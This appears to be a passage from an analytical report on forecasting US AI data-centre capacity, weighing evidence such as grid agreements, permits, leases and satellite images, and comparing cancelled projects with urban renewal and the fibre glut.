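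Zitron's method also probably missed a lot. He searched for press coverage of groundbreakings and openings, which finds only the projects that companies publicise, and Microsoft rents much of its capacity from others. He considers the possibility that he missed projects, but doubts that companies could have built so much without leaving evidence.

He tried another approach using depreciation, the cost that companies spread over the life of equipment once it enters service. If chips last six years, or 24 quarters, and cost $50,000 each:

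number of chips = rise in quarterly depreciation × 24 ÷ $50,000

power = number of chips × 1.2 kW

Zitron calculates that a $400 million rise in depreciation corresponds to 192,000 chips and about 230 MW, and uses this to cast doubt on Microsoft's claimed gigawatt. But $400 million is roughly the increase he reports for Google. Microsoft's depreciation rose by $969 million, which by the same method gives about 465,000 chips and 560 MW. That is still well short of a gigawatt, but it excludes cooling, other equipment and any rented capacity where someone else owns the chips.

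The best test of Zitron's argument is what later happened at the largest sites. In May he wrote that only two buildings were running at Stargate's Abilene campus, each with about 103 MW for computers. He expected the campus to take until mid-2027 to finish. *AI data centers updates* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Abilene had reached 824 MW by 1 November, the full capacity Epoch AI projected. This is eight times 103 MW, so Zitron and Epoch AI agree on the size of each building.

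Zitron had also written that nobody had yet built a 1 GW data centre. On 19 October, Epoch AI's figure for New Carlisle's IT power rose from 910 MW to 1,037 MW. Over the following two and a half weeks, Epoch AI recorded another 465 MW of building progress at Abilene and three other US campuses. The building work took longer than the period in which it was recorded, so this pace can't be extended over a whole year. The increases at the five sites total 592 MW, about as much as Zitron thought the entire industry might add in a quarter or more.

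Zitron considers Epoch AI's capacity estimates unreliable, citing the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which Epoch AI put at 425 MW and he puts at about 300 MW. If Epoch AI had overstated Abilene and New Carlisle by the same proportion, Abilene would have about 580 MW and New Carlisle about 730 MW. New Carlisle would then fall below a gigawatt, but the two sites would still total about 1.3 GW.

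Epoch AI makes large corrections to its estimates. Four days before Abilene reached 824 MW, it raised its estimate for the campus from 421 MW to 618 MW and labelled the change a revision rather than new construction. Its chip counts mostly derive from its power estimates, so they cannot show whether chips are sitting in warehouses.

Nobody appears to have published a full tally of what opened in 2026, so it is too early to score Sightline's prediction. The partial figures depend heavily on what each firm counts. JLL's midyear report puts deliveries at over 2 GW in Dallas–Fort Worth and completions at 1.7 GW in the Austin and San Antonio area. CBRE puts the entire wholesale stock in Dallas–Fort Worth at only 1.4 GW and describes 2026 completions as limited. JLL's completions include many buildings that were never on Sightline's list, so a fair test of the prediction would follow the same 140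 projects to the end of the year.

### How much opponents have stopped

Cancellations increased in 2026. The climate consultancy Relae counted 16 US projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. The firm had counted even more earlier in the year. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), which it published under its former name, Carbon Direct, lists more than 20 cancellations in the first few months.

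Estimates of the money involved vary more. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts halted investment in the third quarter at $64 billion. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts it at about $130 billion, and at $260 billion or more for the year to the end of September. Heatmap considers this an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. A third tracker, Data Center Watch, reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) shows that this total includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones, so it does not measure cancellations alone.

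A gigawatt of capacity costs about $30 billion with computers or $10 billion without, which gives a rough idea of the scale of these sums. Announced investments may or may not include the computers.

| Cancelled in the third quarter | If computers are included | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| $64 billion | 2.1 GW | 6.4 GW |
| $130 billion | 4.3 GW | 13 GW |

CIO Dive reports that the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the US pipeline at 241 GW at the end of 2025, with a third of it in active development. The third-quarter cancellations would be 1% to 5% of that pipeline. Developers have been adding capacity to the pipeline faster than those cancellations removed it, with 36 GW of additions in the first quarter of 2026 according to Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026).

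Over a longer period, nine months, the share is larger. The $260 billion of cancelled projects that Heatmap counted represents 9 to 26 GW, or about 4–11% of the pipeline. Heatmap compares the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026. But the cancelled projects would have spread their spending over several years, so the comparison does not mean that opponents stopped a third of that year's investment.

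These trackers also leave out projects that fail for lack of power, tenants or money. Heatmap counted 25 projects cancelled because of opposition in 2025, up from six the year before, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that they totalled at least 4.7 GW. Yet in Georgia alone, developers cancelled 6 GW of large-load projects in the three months to September 2025, according to Robb. Some of those may not have been data centres, but the comparison suggests that many projects end without a public fight.

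Few of the cancelled projects could have opened in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most had not ordered equipment or signed a grid agreement. Since construction alone takes more than two years on average, a project that loses a zoning vote in late 2026 probably would not have opened before 2029. The year's cancellations therefore mainly affect forecasts of capacity at the end of the decade.

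## Which signs separate real projects from speculative ones

Most of the projects cancelled in 2026 had no equipment on order and no signed grid agreement, so forecasters could have discounted them long before any local vote. Outsiders can often check for such signs of progress, but some are far more informative than others.

### What makes a sign informative

A sign is informative when a speculator would not pay for it. As with deposits on grid requests, the price matters less than what the developer would lose:

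loss if the project fails = amount paid − amount recovered

If a developer buys land for $10 million and can resell it for $9 million, it has risked only $1 million. A $3 million deposit on transformers is a stronger sign of a real project if the developer can't get any of it back. Cleared land was a similarly weak sign in urban renewal because the federal government covered most of the city's loss.

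Land in a good location can be easy to resell. According to the data-centre directory Baxtel, the data-centre company CyrusOne sold a 23.6-acre site in Santa Clara, California, to the property firm Tishman Speyer in July 2026 for $65.4 million, or about $2.8 million an acre. The sale meant CyrusOne did not have to write off whatever it had paid for the site.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers announce 100 projects and 20 of them will open. A forecaster who knows nothing else gives each project a 20% chance. Satellite images show walls at 18 of the 20 that will open and at 12 of the 80 that never will. Of the 30 projects with walls, 18 will open, so seeing walls raises the estimate to 60%. Suppose also that developers issued press releases with opening dates for 18 of the 20, but also for 60 of the other 80. Of those 78 projects, 18 will open, so a press release raises the estimate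 only to 23%.

The same calculation works for any starting estimate if it is written in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A sign's likelihood ratio is the share of successful projects that have it divided by the share of unsuccessful projects that have it. Multiplying a project's initial odds of success by this ratio gives its updated odds. A project with a 20% chance of success starts with odds of 0.25. Walls are present in 90% of successful projects and 15% of unsuccessful ones, a ratio of 6, so seeing them raises the odds to 1.5, or a 60% chance. A press release raises the chance only to 23% (odds of 0.3), because 90% of successful projects and 75% of unsuccessful ones have one, a ratio of 1.2.

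A missing sign is also evidence. In this example, only 2 of the 70 projects without walls (about 3%) will open. This applies only to projects old enough to have walls, because a campus due in 2031 can still be a field in 2026.

The table ranks eleven signs from weakest to strongest, based on a judgement of what a speculator would lose by paying for them.

| Sign | What it costs | What the developer can undo or recover | Where to check | How it misleads |
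|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Almost nothing | Everything | News, company website | Puts the size of the whole campus next to the date of the first phase |
| Land | From a small option fee to millions of dollars an acre | Can let an option lapse or resell the land | County property records | A shell company may hide the buyer |
| Rezoning | Lawyers, studies, hearings | Can sell the land, often for more | Council agendas and minutes | A refusal may not stop the project |
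| Grid request | Often $100,000 or less | Can withdraw and lose the fee | Utility totals, seldom by name | Duplicates |
| Grid agreement with security | Tens of millions for a large campus | May lose much of the security | Regulators' and companies' filings | The utility may deliver late |
| Air and building permits | Engineering work, fees, months of review | Can amend or withdraw | State and local permit databases | An application is not an approval |
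| Named tenant with a binding lease | Years of obligations on both sides | Expensive to break | Company filings, though often secret | A letter of intent is not a lease |
| Closed financing | Interest, fees, the owners' own capital | Banks can sell the debt | Filings, financial press | Lenders may commit before regulators do |
| Paid deposits on equipment | Often 10–15% of the price for on-site power | May lose the deposit or use the equipment elsewhere | Earnings calls, suppliers | An order may cover many sites |
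| Walls and cooling equipment | Roughly a fifth to a quarter of construction cost for the shell alone | Can only sell the building | Satellite images | The building may have no power |
| Energising | Most of the cost of construction | Very little | Company statements, thermal images | The first phase may be small |

### Announcements, land and zoning

Knuhtsen and colleagues found no public progress by June 2026 on either Data City or APR Energy's Texas campus, and little on the website of Data City's developer except a contact button. The best evidence against APR's schedule was already in its announcement, which showed that the company was still inviting partners less than a year before the first phase was due.

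A project announced before it has its approvals may still be real. Cloudburst lacked many approvals when it announced its San Marcos campus, so its plan to open the first 50 MW in 2026 was unrealistic. But it broke ground in November 2025, and the county approved the project, worth more than $10 billion, in April 2026. In June the company had still not started on the shell of the first building. If the work takes the typical 18 months from groundbreaking, the first phase will have power around May 2027. The project looks real even though its schedule was wrong, so forecasters should estimate separately whether a project will open and when.

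Secured land is a slightly better sign of a real project than a press release, but the term can mean anything from a completed purchase to a few months' exclusive right to negotiate. Rezoning takes more work, but a landowner who never plans to build may still pay for it, because permission to build a data centre can raise the land's price.

A refusal can also be a misleading sign, because the project may still go ahead. According to Fortune (2026), construction began on a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, a few weeks after residents voted against it. A lost vote should lower the estimated chance that a project gets built, but by less if the developer has money, a tenant and other legal routes to approval.

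### Grid agreements and permits

The Ohio and Texas rules required developers to commit money to their requests for power. A signed agreement with security is good evidence that a developer is serious, but weaker evidence that the power will arrive on time, because that also depends on the utility.

Digital Realty, which owns more than 300 data centres, applied in 2019 to build one in Santa Clara. STACK Infrastructure sought planning approval for another nearby in 2021. Each company put up a building meant to supply 48 MW to computers, and each had an agreement with the city's utility, Silicon Valley Power. Gittelsohn and Ma (2025) reported in *Data centers in Nvidia’s hometown stand empty awaiting power* that both buildings were empty in November 2025. The utility was carrying out a $450 million upgrade to serve them and other customers, which it expected to finish in 2028.

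An empty building like this costs a lot to build. Digital Realty's finished US data centres cost an average of $13.3 million per megawatt, and the shell accounts for 20–25% of that. At that average, a 48 MW data centre would cost about $640 million and its shell $130–160 million, and Santa Clara is more expensive than average. Few speculators would spend that much. A company confident of finding tenants might, because it would lose more by having power and no building to use it in. A Digital Realty spokesman told Gittelsohn and Ma that the company is sometimes "a little early."

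The companies' own descriptions did not make the power shortage obvious. In its brochure, STACK offered 12 MW for immediate lease, with room to expand to 48 MW. Digital Realty said it was working to get the rest of its 48 MW by the end of 2025, more than two years before the utility expected to finish the upgrade. The shortage probably continued into 2026. That April, the utility began testing data centres that can adjust their consumption, to try to free up capacity, according to the City of Santa Clara's *Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI Launch Pilot* (2026).

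Air permits are among the most useful public documents because developers have to disclose details in them that they leave out of press releases. Cleanview, which tracks how data centres get their power, uses the permits to identify turbine models and capacities. Epoch AI uses them to count backup generators, which developers often size to cover a site's peak demand. The generator count is a less reliable guide to peak demand at the largest AI sites, where backup capacity is increasingly far below the peak.

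An application can also show that a developer has not yet bought its equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that Oracle's partners on a New Mexico campus applied to run 34 turbines of two models "depending on availability for purchase", which suggests they had not yet ordered the turbines.

### Tenants, lenders and deposits

A binding lease is a strong sign because a second company has examined the site and agreed to pay for it. According to CBRE figures quoted by Gittelsohn and Ma, tenants had committed to 74.3% of the US capacity under construction in late 2025. A lease therefore helps identify which announced projects will reach construction, but it is less useful for choosing between projects already under construction, since most of those have tenants.

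The absence of a named tenant is weak evidence that a project is speculative, because AI companies and their landlords often keep their agreements secret. Reports of an interested tenant can be just as hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI would take 600 MW at other Stargate sites instead of in an expansion near the Abilene campus. Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering the expansion space. Oracle replied that its agreement to develop 4.5 GW with OpenAI was on track. If all of this is right, a forecaster should lower the estimate for the Abilene expansion but not the one for national capacity.

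Financing counts as closed only when lenders have signed, but failed talks don't prove that a project has been cancelled. The investment firm Blue Owl had been expected to arrange about $10 billion for the Saline project, and its withdrawal from the talks in December 2025 cast doubt on the project's survival, according to w.media's *Oracle scrambles to calm nerves after stocks fall* (2025). Builders were at work by the following May.

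Deposits on equipment are harder for outsiders to find. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly prepay 10–15% of the price. A deposit of $100–150 million on a $1 billion order would put off nearly any speculator. But a company with many sites can use the equipment elsewhere. Oracle's agreement with the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, for example, covers up to 2.8 GW across its US data centres, so it is good evidence that Oracle wants the power but weaker evidence that any one site will be built.

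### Walls, chillers and live power

Anyone can check construction using satellite images. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and free ones are often sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. The study examined Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match what was on the ground.

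Cooling equipment is a better sign than walls, since a warehouse also has walls. It also gives an estimate of how much computing a building can support:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than computers. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, this method's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated an implausible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so its absence does not show that a building is unfinished.

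Having several kinds of evidence helps. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at Abilene, from 139 to 190 MW, based on company reports, chips and cooling equipment. It settled on 147 MW.

At the campus that DataOne was building for Nebius in New Jersey, the chillers were a better sign of usable capacity than the building's shell. DataOne had never built a data centre in the United States, but it put up the shell of the first 50 MW building remarkably fast. In September 2025 an executive described the whole building as close to delivery. Satellite images that month showed chillers for only 25 MW, and the second set was still not in place on 15 December. An estimate based on the shell would have been twice what the site could run.

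Images also gave early signs of delay at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, where CoreWeave was the tenant. Core Scientific had planned to start deliveries to CoreWeave by mid-2025, and later promised 250 MW across its sites by the end of the year. It blamed the delays first on permits and design changes for new Nvidia hardware, then on weather and construction. On 29 October 2025 several buildings at Denton still had no chillers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss its target. CoreWeave's contract was good evidence that the campus would be used, but not that it would be ready on time.

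A live power supply is the strongest sign that a project is real, as long as the forecaster checks how many megawatts it provides. The New Jersey campus had power by mid-December 2025, but only for about a quarter of the promised capacity. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to help judge whether a site is running.

### A well-funded campus without gas

Project Jupiter, the Oracle and STACK campus in New Mexico, has most of the strong signs but still has no gas supply. Construction began in September 2025, and Oracle is to lease the campus for 18 years and run it for OpenAI, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter*. On 7 November, Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported that about 20 banks were financing construction. STACK Infrastructure had promoted the campus's own power plant as a quick way to bring capacity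 online.

State regulators received the applications for that power plant ten days after the loan was reported, so the banks had agreed to lend before anyone knew whether the plant would get a permit. The lead banks also planned to sell the debt to other lenders and expected commitments by late November, according to Construction Owners' *$18B Financing Secured for New Mexico Oracle-Linked Data Center* (2025). The loan was good evidence of confidence in Oracle's lease, but not an independent check on the power supply.

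The first clear warning came in the regulators' letters of December 2025. The developers had split the gas turbines between two plants and asked to limit each to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, because stricter rules apply above that. The regulators calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. An outsider who read the letters had reason to doubt that the campus would start operating in late 2026, as publicly scheduled. That month Fortune (2025) quoted the data-centre researcher Jonathan Koomey, who thought Jupiter was probably one of the Oracle sites that had reportedly slipped from 2027 to 2028.

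Oracle's later switch to fuel cells still left the project dependent on gas from a 17-mile pipeline. The pipeline would cost about $60 million, or 0.04% of the $165 billion that the developers have talked of investing. New Mexico's land commissioner refused in March and again in July to let it cross state land. The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reports that the pipeline company then moved the opening from August 2026 to February 2027.

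By October Oracle was considering trucking in gas, as it has done for over a year at a data centre in Salt Lake City (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day. If a tanker of liquefied gas holds the equivalent of about 0.8 million cubic feet, replacing the pipeline's full capacity would take about 500 deliveries a day. Trucks are therefore a more plausible way to start the first phase than to run the whole campus.

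In April 2026, seven months after construction began, the Project Jupiter site had foundations but no walls, whereas Abilene had its first shell six months after land clearing began. The buildings had progressed by October, when cranes and cooling equipment were on the site. Gentin (2026) reports in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that developers had not started building the power plant because they were still waiting for the air permit.

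The state had been expected to decide on that permit in November, but emails described in Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) suggest the decision could come later because independent modelling had found more pollution than the developers predicted. Oracle then promised to cut emissions by more than 30%. At the end of October, neither the state's environment department nor the hearing officer would rule on a timetable that Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) calls unrealistic.

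Oracle has said that construction is on schedule. That may be true of the buildings, but the empty data centres in Santa Clara show that a finished building can wait years for power.

A forecaster who multiplies likelihood ratios could easily be too optimistic about Jupiter, because the signs overlap. Lenders usually want to see a lease first, so a loan adds less evidence once the forecaster knows about the lease. Suppose, again for illustration, that a lease and a loan are each six times as common among projects that open as among those that do not. Starting from 20%, multiplying both ratios gives odds of 0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9, or 90%. If loans are only twice as common among leased projects that open as among those that do not, the odds are 0.25 × 6 × 2 = 3, or 75%.

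Even 75% could be too high for a particular date, because the campus cannot run before it has fuel:

chance of opening by a date ≤ chance of having gas by that date

If gas has a 40% chance of reaching the site by the end of 2027, the site's chance of opening by then cannot exceed 40%, however many banks have lent money. Money can still raise that 40%, since a rich company can pay for trucks or a new design.

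### The two-of-three rule

Knuhtsen and colleagues offer a simpler test. They consider that a project begins to leave the high-risk phase once it has at least two, and preferably three, of the following:

- **Land:** a purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long lease, an exclusivity agreement or control through an affiliated company.
- **Power:** a grid connection or the purchase of on-site generation.
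- **Permits:** approval for construction and, where needed, an air permit for on-site generation.

They also call it crucial to order equipment that takes a long time to arrive, but they do not include this in the count.

The rule is sensible because it requires different kinds of progress, which are harder for a speculator to fake than a single kind. But Jupiter passes by meeting two of the three conditions. It has land and has arranged to buy fuel cells, although it lacks the air permit and the gas to run them. Knuhtsen and colleagues themselves expect no power there before 2029. The Santa Clara buildings appear to meet all three conditions, since their developers had sites, utility agreements and permission to build.

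These cases show that the rule cannot predict dates, but they do not refute it, because all three projects may well open. The definitions are also loose, since an exclusivity agreement may cost a developer very little and a fuel cell is useless without fuel. A stricter version would count on-site power only when the developer has secured both the equipment and the fuel, and grid power only when the utility has committed to a delivery date. The rule also leaves out tenants, so a developer could pass with land and permits but no tenant.

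Knuhtsen and colleagues do not say how many projects that passed the rule later opened. To support their forecasts in general, they cite examples they chose themselves, such as their early warnings about Denton and New Jersey. Their claim to have successfully predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026 is weaker evidence, because they were writing in June and could compare the prediction only with CoreWeave's own guidance.

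A proper test of the rule would start with every project announced by a date such as January 2023, including those that later disappeared. Researchers would score each project using only documents available at the time, then record how many had opened by the end of 2026, and at what size. The rule would be very useful if 60% of the projects that met it had opened and only 10% of those that did not, but it would hardly matter if the figures were 60% and 50%. The test should also compare the rule with a single sign, such as a binding lease, which might predict openings just as well.

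Hyperscalers would need a separate count. They usually have land, power and permits, and they usually finish the projects they start, so including them would make the rule look accurate even if it did not work for separating newcomers' real projects from their speculative ones.

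## Where the comparison with cleared land holds and where it fails

No published records show how often data-centre projects with land, power and permits go on to open. Urban renewal has a much longer record, but no study appears to have tested whether the history of cleared land predicts anything about data centres. The comparison therefore depends on how similar cleared land and data-centre projects are in the factors that determine whether anyone builds.

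The last column of the table gives each feature's likely effect on non-completion, meaning the share of announced data centres that developers never build.

| Feature | Cleared city land | Data centres | Effect on non-completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the early steps | Mostly the public | Mostly the developer | Raises it for announcements, lowers it once construction starts |
| Committed user | Seldom before demolition | Rare for newcomers' announcements, usual by construction | Raises it for announcements, lowers it once construction starts |
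| Demand | Often weak | Very strong in 2026 | Lowers it |
| Ability to move elsewhere | None | Considerable | Raises it for sites, lowers it for the country |
| Same demand counted twice | Sometimes, between neighbouring places | Often | Raises it for sites only |
| Loss if nobody builds | Homes, businesses, tax revenue | Little before construction, billions after | Raises it before construction, lowers it after |

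### Money, users and demand

Public money funded an urban renewal project through demolition before any builder had to commit. A data-centre developer mostly risks its own money, so it usually stops early if no user appears. This leaves many more abandoned announcements than abandoned buildings. A cleared block in 1960 is closer to a data centre that has only been announced, because neither has a user, even though the block may look like a construction site.

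Stopping becomes expensive once construction is under way. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of power for the computers, with $30 billion spent on computing hardware and $14 billion on everything else. A company that never fills a finished building could lose much of the $14 billion. But it can cancel the chips or send them to another site, whereas a city could not put back the houses it had cleared.

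Cleared land and data centres differ most in demand. In the part of Detroit that Hackworth described, an investor would have lost nearly $100,000 on a new house even if the land had been free. CIO Dive reports that vacancy in the main data-centre markets that CBRE tracks fell to 1.4% in late 2025, even though supply had grown by 36%. Landlords in those markets can therefore expect to lease almost all the capacity they finish.

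Demand for data centres makes announced projects more likely to be completed only while it lasts, and many of the projects now in the pipeline will not open until the 2030s. The demand also comes from a handful of companies. Between December 2024 and April 2025 Microsoft slowed or paused projects in Wisconsin and Ohio, and analysts at TD Cowen reported that it was also cancelling some US leases, according to Fortune (2025). Rust Belt cities lost their residents over decades, whereas one or two companies could remove a large part of data-centre demand within months.

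### From a screen factory to data centres

Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of about 28,000 people, has had both kinds of project. In July 2017 the Taiwanese electronics company Foxconn announced plans for a flat-screen factory there, promising to invest $10 billion and create 13,000 jobs. Local officials set out to acquire almost 3,000 acres for it, according to BizTimes.

That November the village and Racine County created a special tax district to pay for land, roads and utilities and recover the money from taxes on the new development. It covers 3,921 acres, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Tax Incremental District No. 5*. The planned public investment rose from $764 million to $911 million, on top of a state offer of about $3 billion, according to *Owners Near Foxconn Say They Were Misled. Now Their Homes Are Gone*, an investigation by Wisconsin Public Radio and the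 non-profit newsroom Wisconsin Watch.

By late July 2019 the village had paid just over $152 million for 132 properties, plus $7.9 million in relocation costs. About 100 homeowners sold, and contractors demolished dozens of houses, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023). The village told some owners that it needed their land to widen roads. Officials had dropped the plan to widen one of those roads by December 2017, according to state emails that WPR obtained, but the village still sent a family on that road a relocation order three months later. Their house came down in June 2019. The village's project director replied that the family had asked to sell the whole property.

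Officials also used the legal tools of urban renewal. In 2018 the village discussed declaring the remaining owners' properties blighted (Racine County Eye, 2018). Its development authority then approved a plan for about 2,900 acres that would help it take land by eminent domain (Urban Milwaukee, *2,900-Acre Plan for Foxconn Passed*).

Foxconn put up several buildings, including one of nearly a million square feet, but it abandoned its plan for the original factory. By the end of 2024 it had invested nearly $717 million and created 1,242 jobs, according to WEDC, the state's economic development agency. That is about 7% of the promised investment and 10% of the promised jobs. The state had cut its maximum subsidy to $80 million in 2021.

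Most urban renewal agencies cleared land without a buyer, but Mount Pleasant had a named user with a contract. According to Racine County, Foxconn advanced $60 million for land and guaranteed, until the end of 2047, the tax revenue that a $1.4 billion campus would produce. The campus is worth less than that, so Foxconn has to make up the missing revenue. *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025* (Conquest-Ware, 2026) reports that it paid nearly $30 million for the first two years. If it paid $15 million a year for all 25 years, the total would be $375 million, less than 4% of the investment it had promised. The guarantee has helped repay the public debt, but it was too small to make Foxconn build.

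In March 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy 315 acres of the land pledged to Foxconn. It paid nearly $50.1 million, or about $159,000 an acre, roughly three times what the village had paid for bare land. Urban renewal agencies, by contrast, usually sold land for less than it had cost them. But the village and county had spent heavily on infrastructure in the meantime, and the proceeds left after the village's costs went to Foxconn to repay part of its advance.

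Microsoft's contract required it to start the first building by July 2026, but it started in August 2023, according to the *Microsoft Expansion Fact Sheet* (2023) from the county's development corporation, RCEDC. Later that year the village board approved a deal for about 1,030 more acres. WPR reported that Microsoft had to build at least four data centres and received no public financial incentives. By early 2025 the company owned almost 1,900 acres.

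*Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (Lehr, 2026) reports that the first data centre was fully operational by June 2026. Microsoft expects to finish a second next door by 2028. The village has approved site plans for up to 15 more, which Microsoft could build over the next decade. Local officials met little opposition. They said this was because the village had already set the land aside for large-scale industry and equipped it with infrastructure, according to FOX6's *Mount Pleasant advances Microsoft expansion project with little opposition*.

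Mount Pleasant therefore counts as a failure or a success depending on whether a forecaster wanted to predict screen production or land use. A forecast of screen production that included Foxconn's factory would have been badly wrong, but anyone who wrote off the land in 2021 would have been wrong within two years. A data-centre developer might likewise cancel a campus and sell the land for warehouses, which would put the land to use without adding the planned computing capacity.

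### The expansion that OpenAI dropped

On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that the two companies had given up plans to expand their Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, after negotiations dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. It also reported that Meta was considering the space. Oracle and OpenAI had never signed the lease for about 600 MW, and the eight buildings already under way were unaffected.

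Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* gives another explanation, from the technology news site The Information. Power for the expansion was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips. If so, OpenAI gave up the site partly because it would have been ready too late. Nvidia reportedly paid the developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit to hold the space and then approached Meta, hoping to keep a rival's chips out.

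The space went to Microsoft. On 27 March, three weeks after Bloomberg's report, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW campus next to the existing one, with its own power plant and two buildings for Microsoft. The buildings would have 672 MW for computers, split equally between them. Crusoe had begun clearing the land and expected to energise the first building in mid-2027. In June, Meta signed deals with Crusoe for about 1.6 GW at other sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*).

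A tracker that recorded 600 MW as cancelled in early March would have been right about the lease but wrong about the site's planned capacity. Crusoe now plans 2.1 GW at Abilene, slightly more than the nearly 2 GW under the dropped plan. The change may have caused little delay, since The Information had not expected power there until about March 2027.

In March, the safest choice would have been to leave the national forecast unchanged. It would also be a mistake to add both Microsoft's 900 MW and another 600 MW for OpenAI. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure said the company had put the capacity in "other locations", without saying which. Those may be sites that OpenAI and Oracle had already announced under their 4.5 GW agreement. Builders had broken ground on a Michigan campus by June,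 for example, but the companies had planned it before they dropped the Abilene expansion. Microsoft might also have built somewhere else if the space had not become available.

Another Crusoe site took longer to sell. Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass had planned a 1.8 GW campus at Cheyenne, Wyoming, but Crusoe paused it in June 2026. *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (ServerNews, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the customer had asked for the pause, while *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (Collins, 2026) reports that Crusoe had failed to win customers, including Google. On 6 November Crusoe announced that Google had bought the site. The sale makes a data centre there more likely, but hyperscalers often hold more land than they use, and the announcement gives no construction date.

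### Lost sites and lost capacity

Suppose five developers each want one 500 MW campus, and each announces it at two sites. The announcements add up to 5 GW. Four developers build and the fifth gives up. Six of the ten sites have failed, but only one of the five intended campuses has been lost.

A forecaster can reach the right answer from either count:

5 GW announced × 40% of sites built = 2 GW

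2.5 GW wanted × 80% of campuses built = 2 GW

Removing the duplicates and then applying the failure rate for sites subtracts the duplicates twice. This gives 2.5 GW × 40% = 1 GW, half the true figure.

Urban renewal figures rarely need this correction, because the purpose was to rebuild a particular place. If a cleared block in St. Louis stayed empty, the plan for that block had failed, even if the builder put up the same offices in a suburb. Collins and Shester's weak county-level results are consistent with this kind of movement. A count of empty blocks would also have exaggerated how many buildings the country as a whole had lost, because it would have missed the offices built elsewhere.

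A developer facing a hostile county board can move a planned data centre to another county. But moving does not help if the problem is a national shortage of transformers, turbines or chips, because developers in different counties still compete for the same factories' output.

Moving also takes time. Hyperscalers spend an average of three years on a site before construction and 2.3 years building, according to BloombergNEF. If a hyperscaler lost a site in late 2026 and started again on new land, the replacement would open in about 2032. The loss would then reduce capacity in 2029 but not in 2035. A company that already held a spare site with power could move much faster, which is one reason to hold spare land.

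### Capacity that companies build and do not use

Some analysts compare data centres with optical fibre instead. Around 2000, telecommunications companies laid far more cable than their customers needed, and much of it carried no traffic for years. Those companies had built what they planned, whereas many cleared blocks stood empty because nobody built on them.

The two failures affect different parts of a forecast:

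capacity in use = announced capacity × share built × share of built capacity in use

The history of cleared land is relevant to how much announced capacity gets built, and the history of fibre is relevant to how much of the built capacity gets used. Suppose developers announce 10 GW and only 4 GW is running on the expected date. If they built only 4 GW, the other 6 GW may take years or never arrive. If they built all 10 GW, owners could start using the idle 6 GW as soon as they had chips and customers. A forecaster who treated these cases alike could miss a sudden increase in computing power.

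The low vacancy rate is evidence against a present glut, but it does not show what share of announced campuses developers will build, because it covers only campuses that already exist. Queue withdrawals and satellite images are more useful for estimating that share.

The two failures also partly offset each other, because the more speculative projects developers abandon, the less likely a glut becomes. Forecasters who predict both mass cancellations and mass overbuilding need to explain which projects they expect to fail in each way, or which failure they expect first. A glut in 2028, for example, could lead developers to cancel projects due in 2031.

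Hyperscalers are investing so much that they could end up with overcapacity, although they are taking steps to limit the risk, Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro wrote in a report quoted by CIO Dive. Unused fibre kept much of its usefulness because a later owner could add new equipment at each end. Data-centre buildings and grid connections also last. But Microsoft put two thirds of its $37.5 billion of capital spending in the last quarter of 2025 into short-lived assets, mostly processors. A powered hall that goes two years without a tenant may still be valuable, but the chips inside it could be a generation or two out of date.

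### Why famous empty sites cannot supply a completion rate

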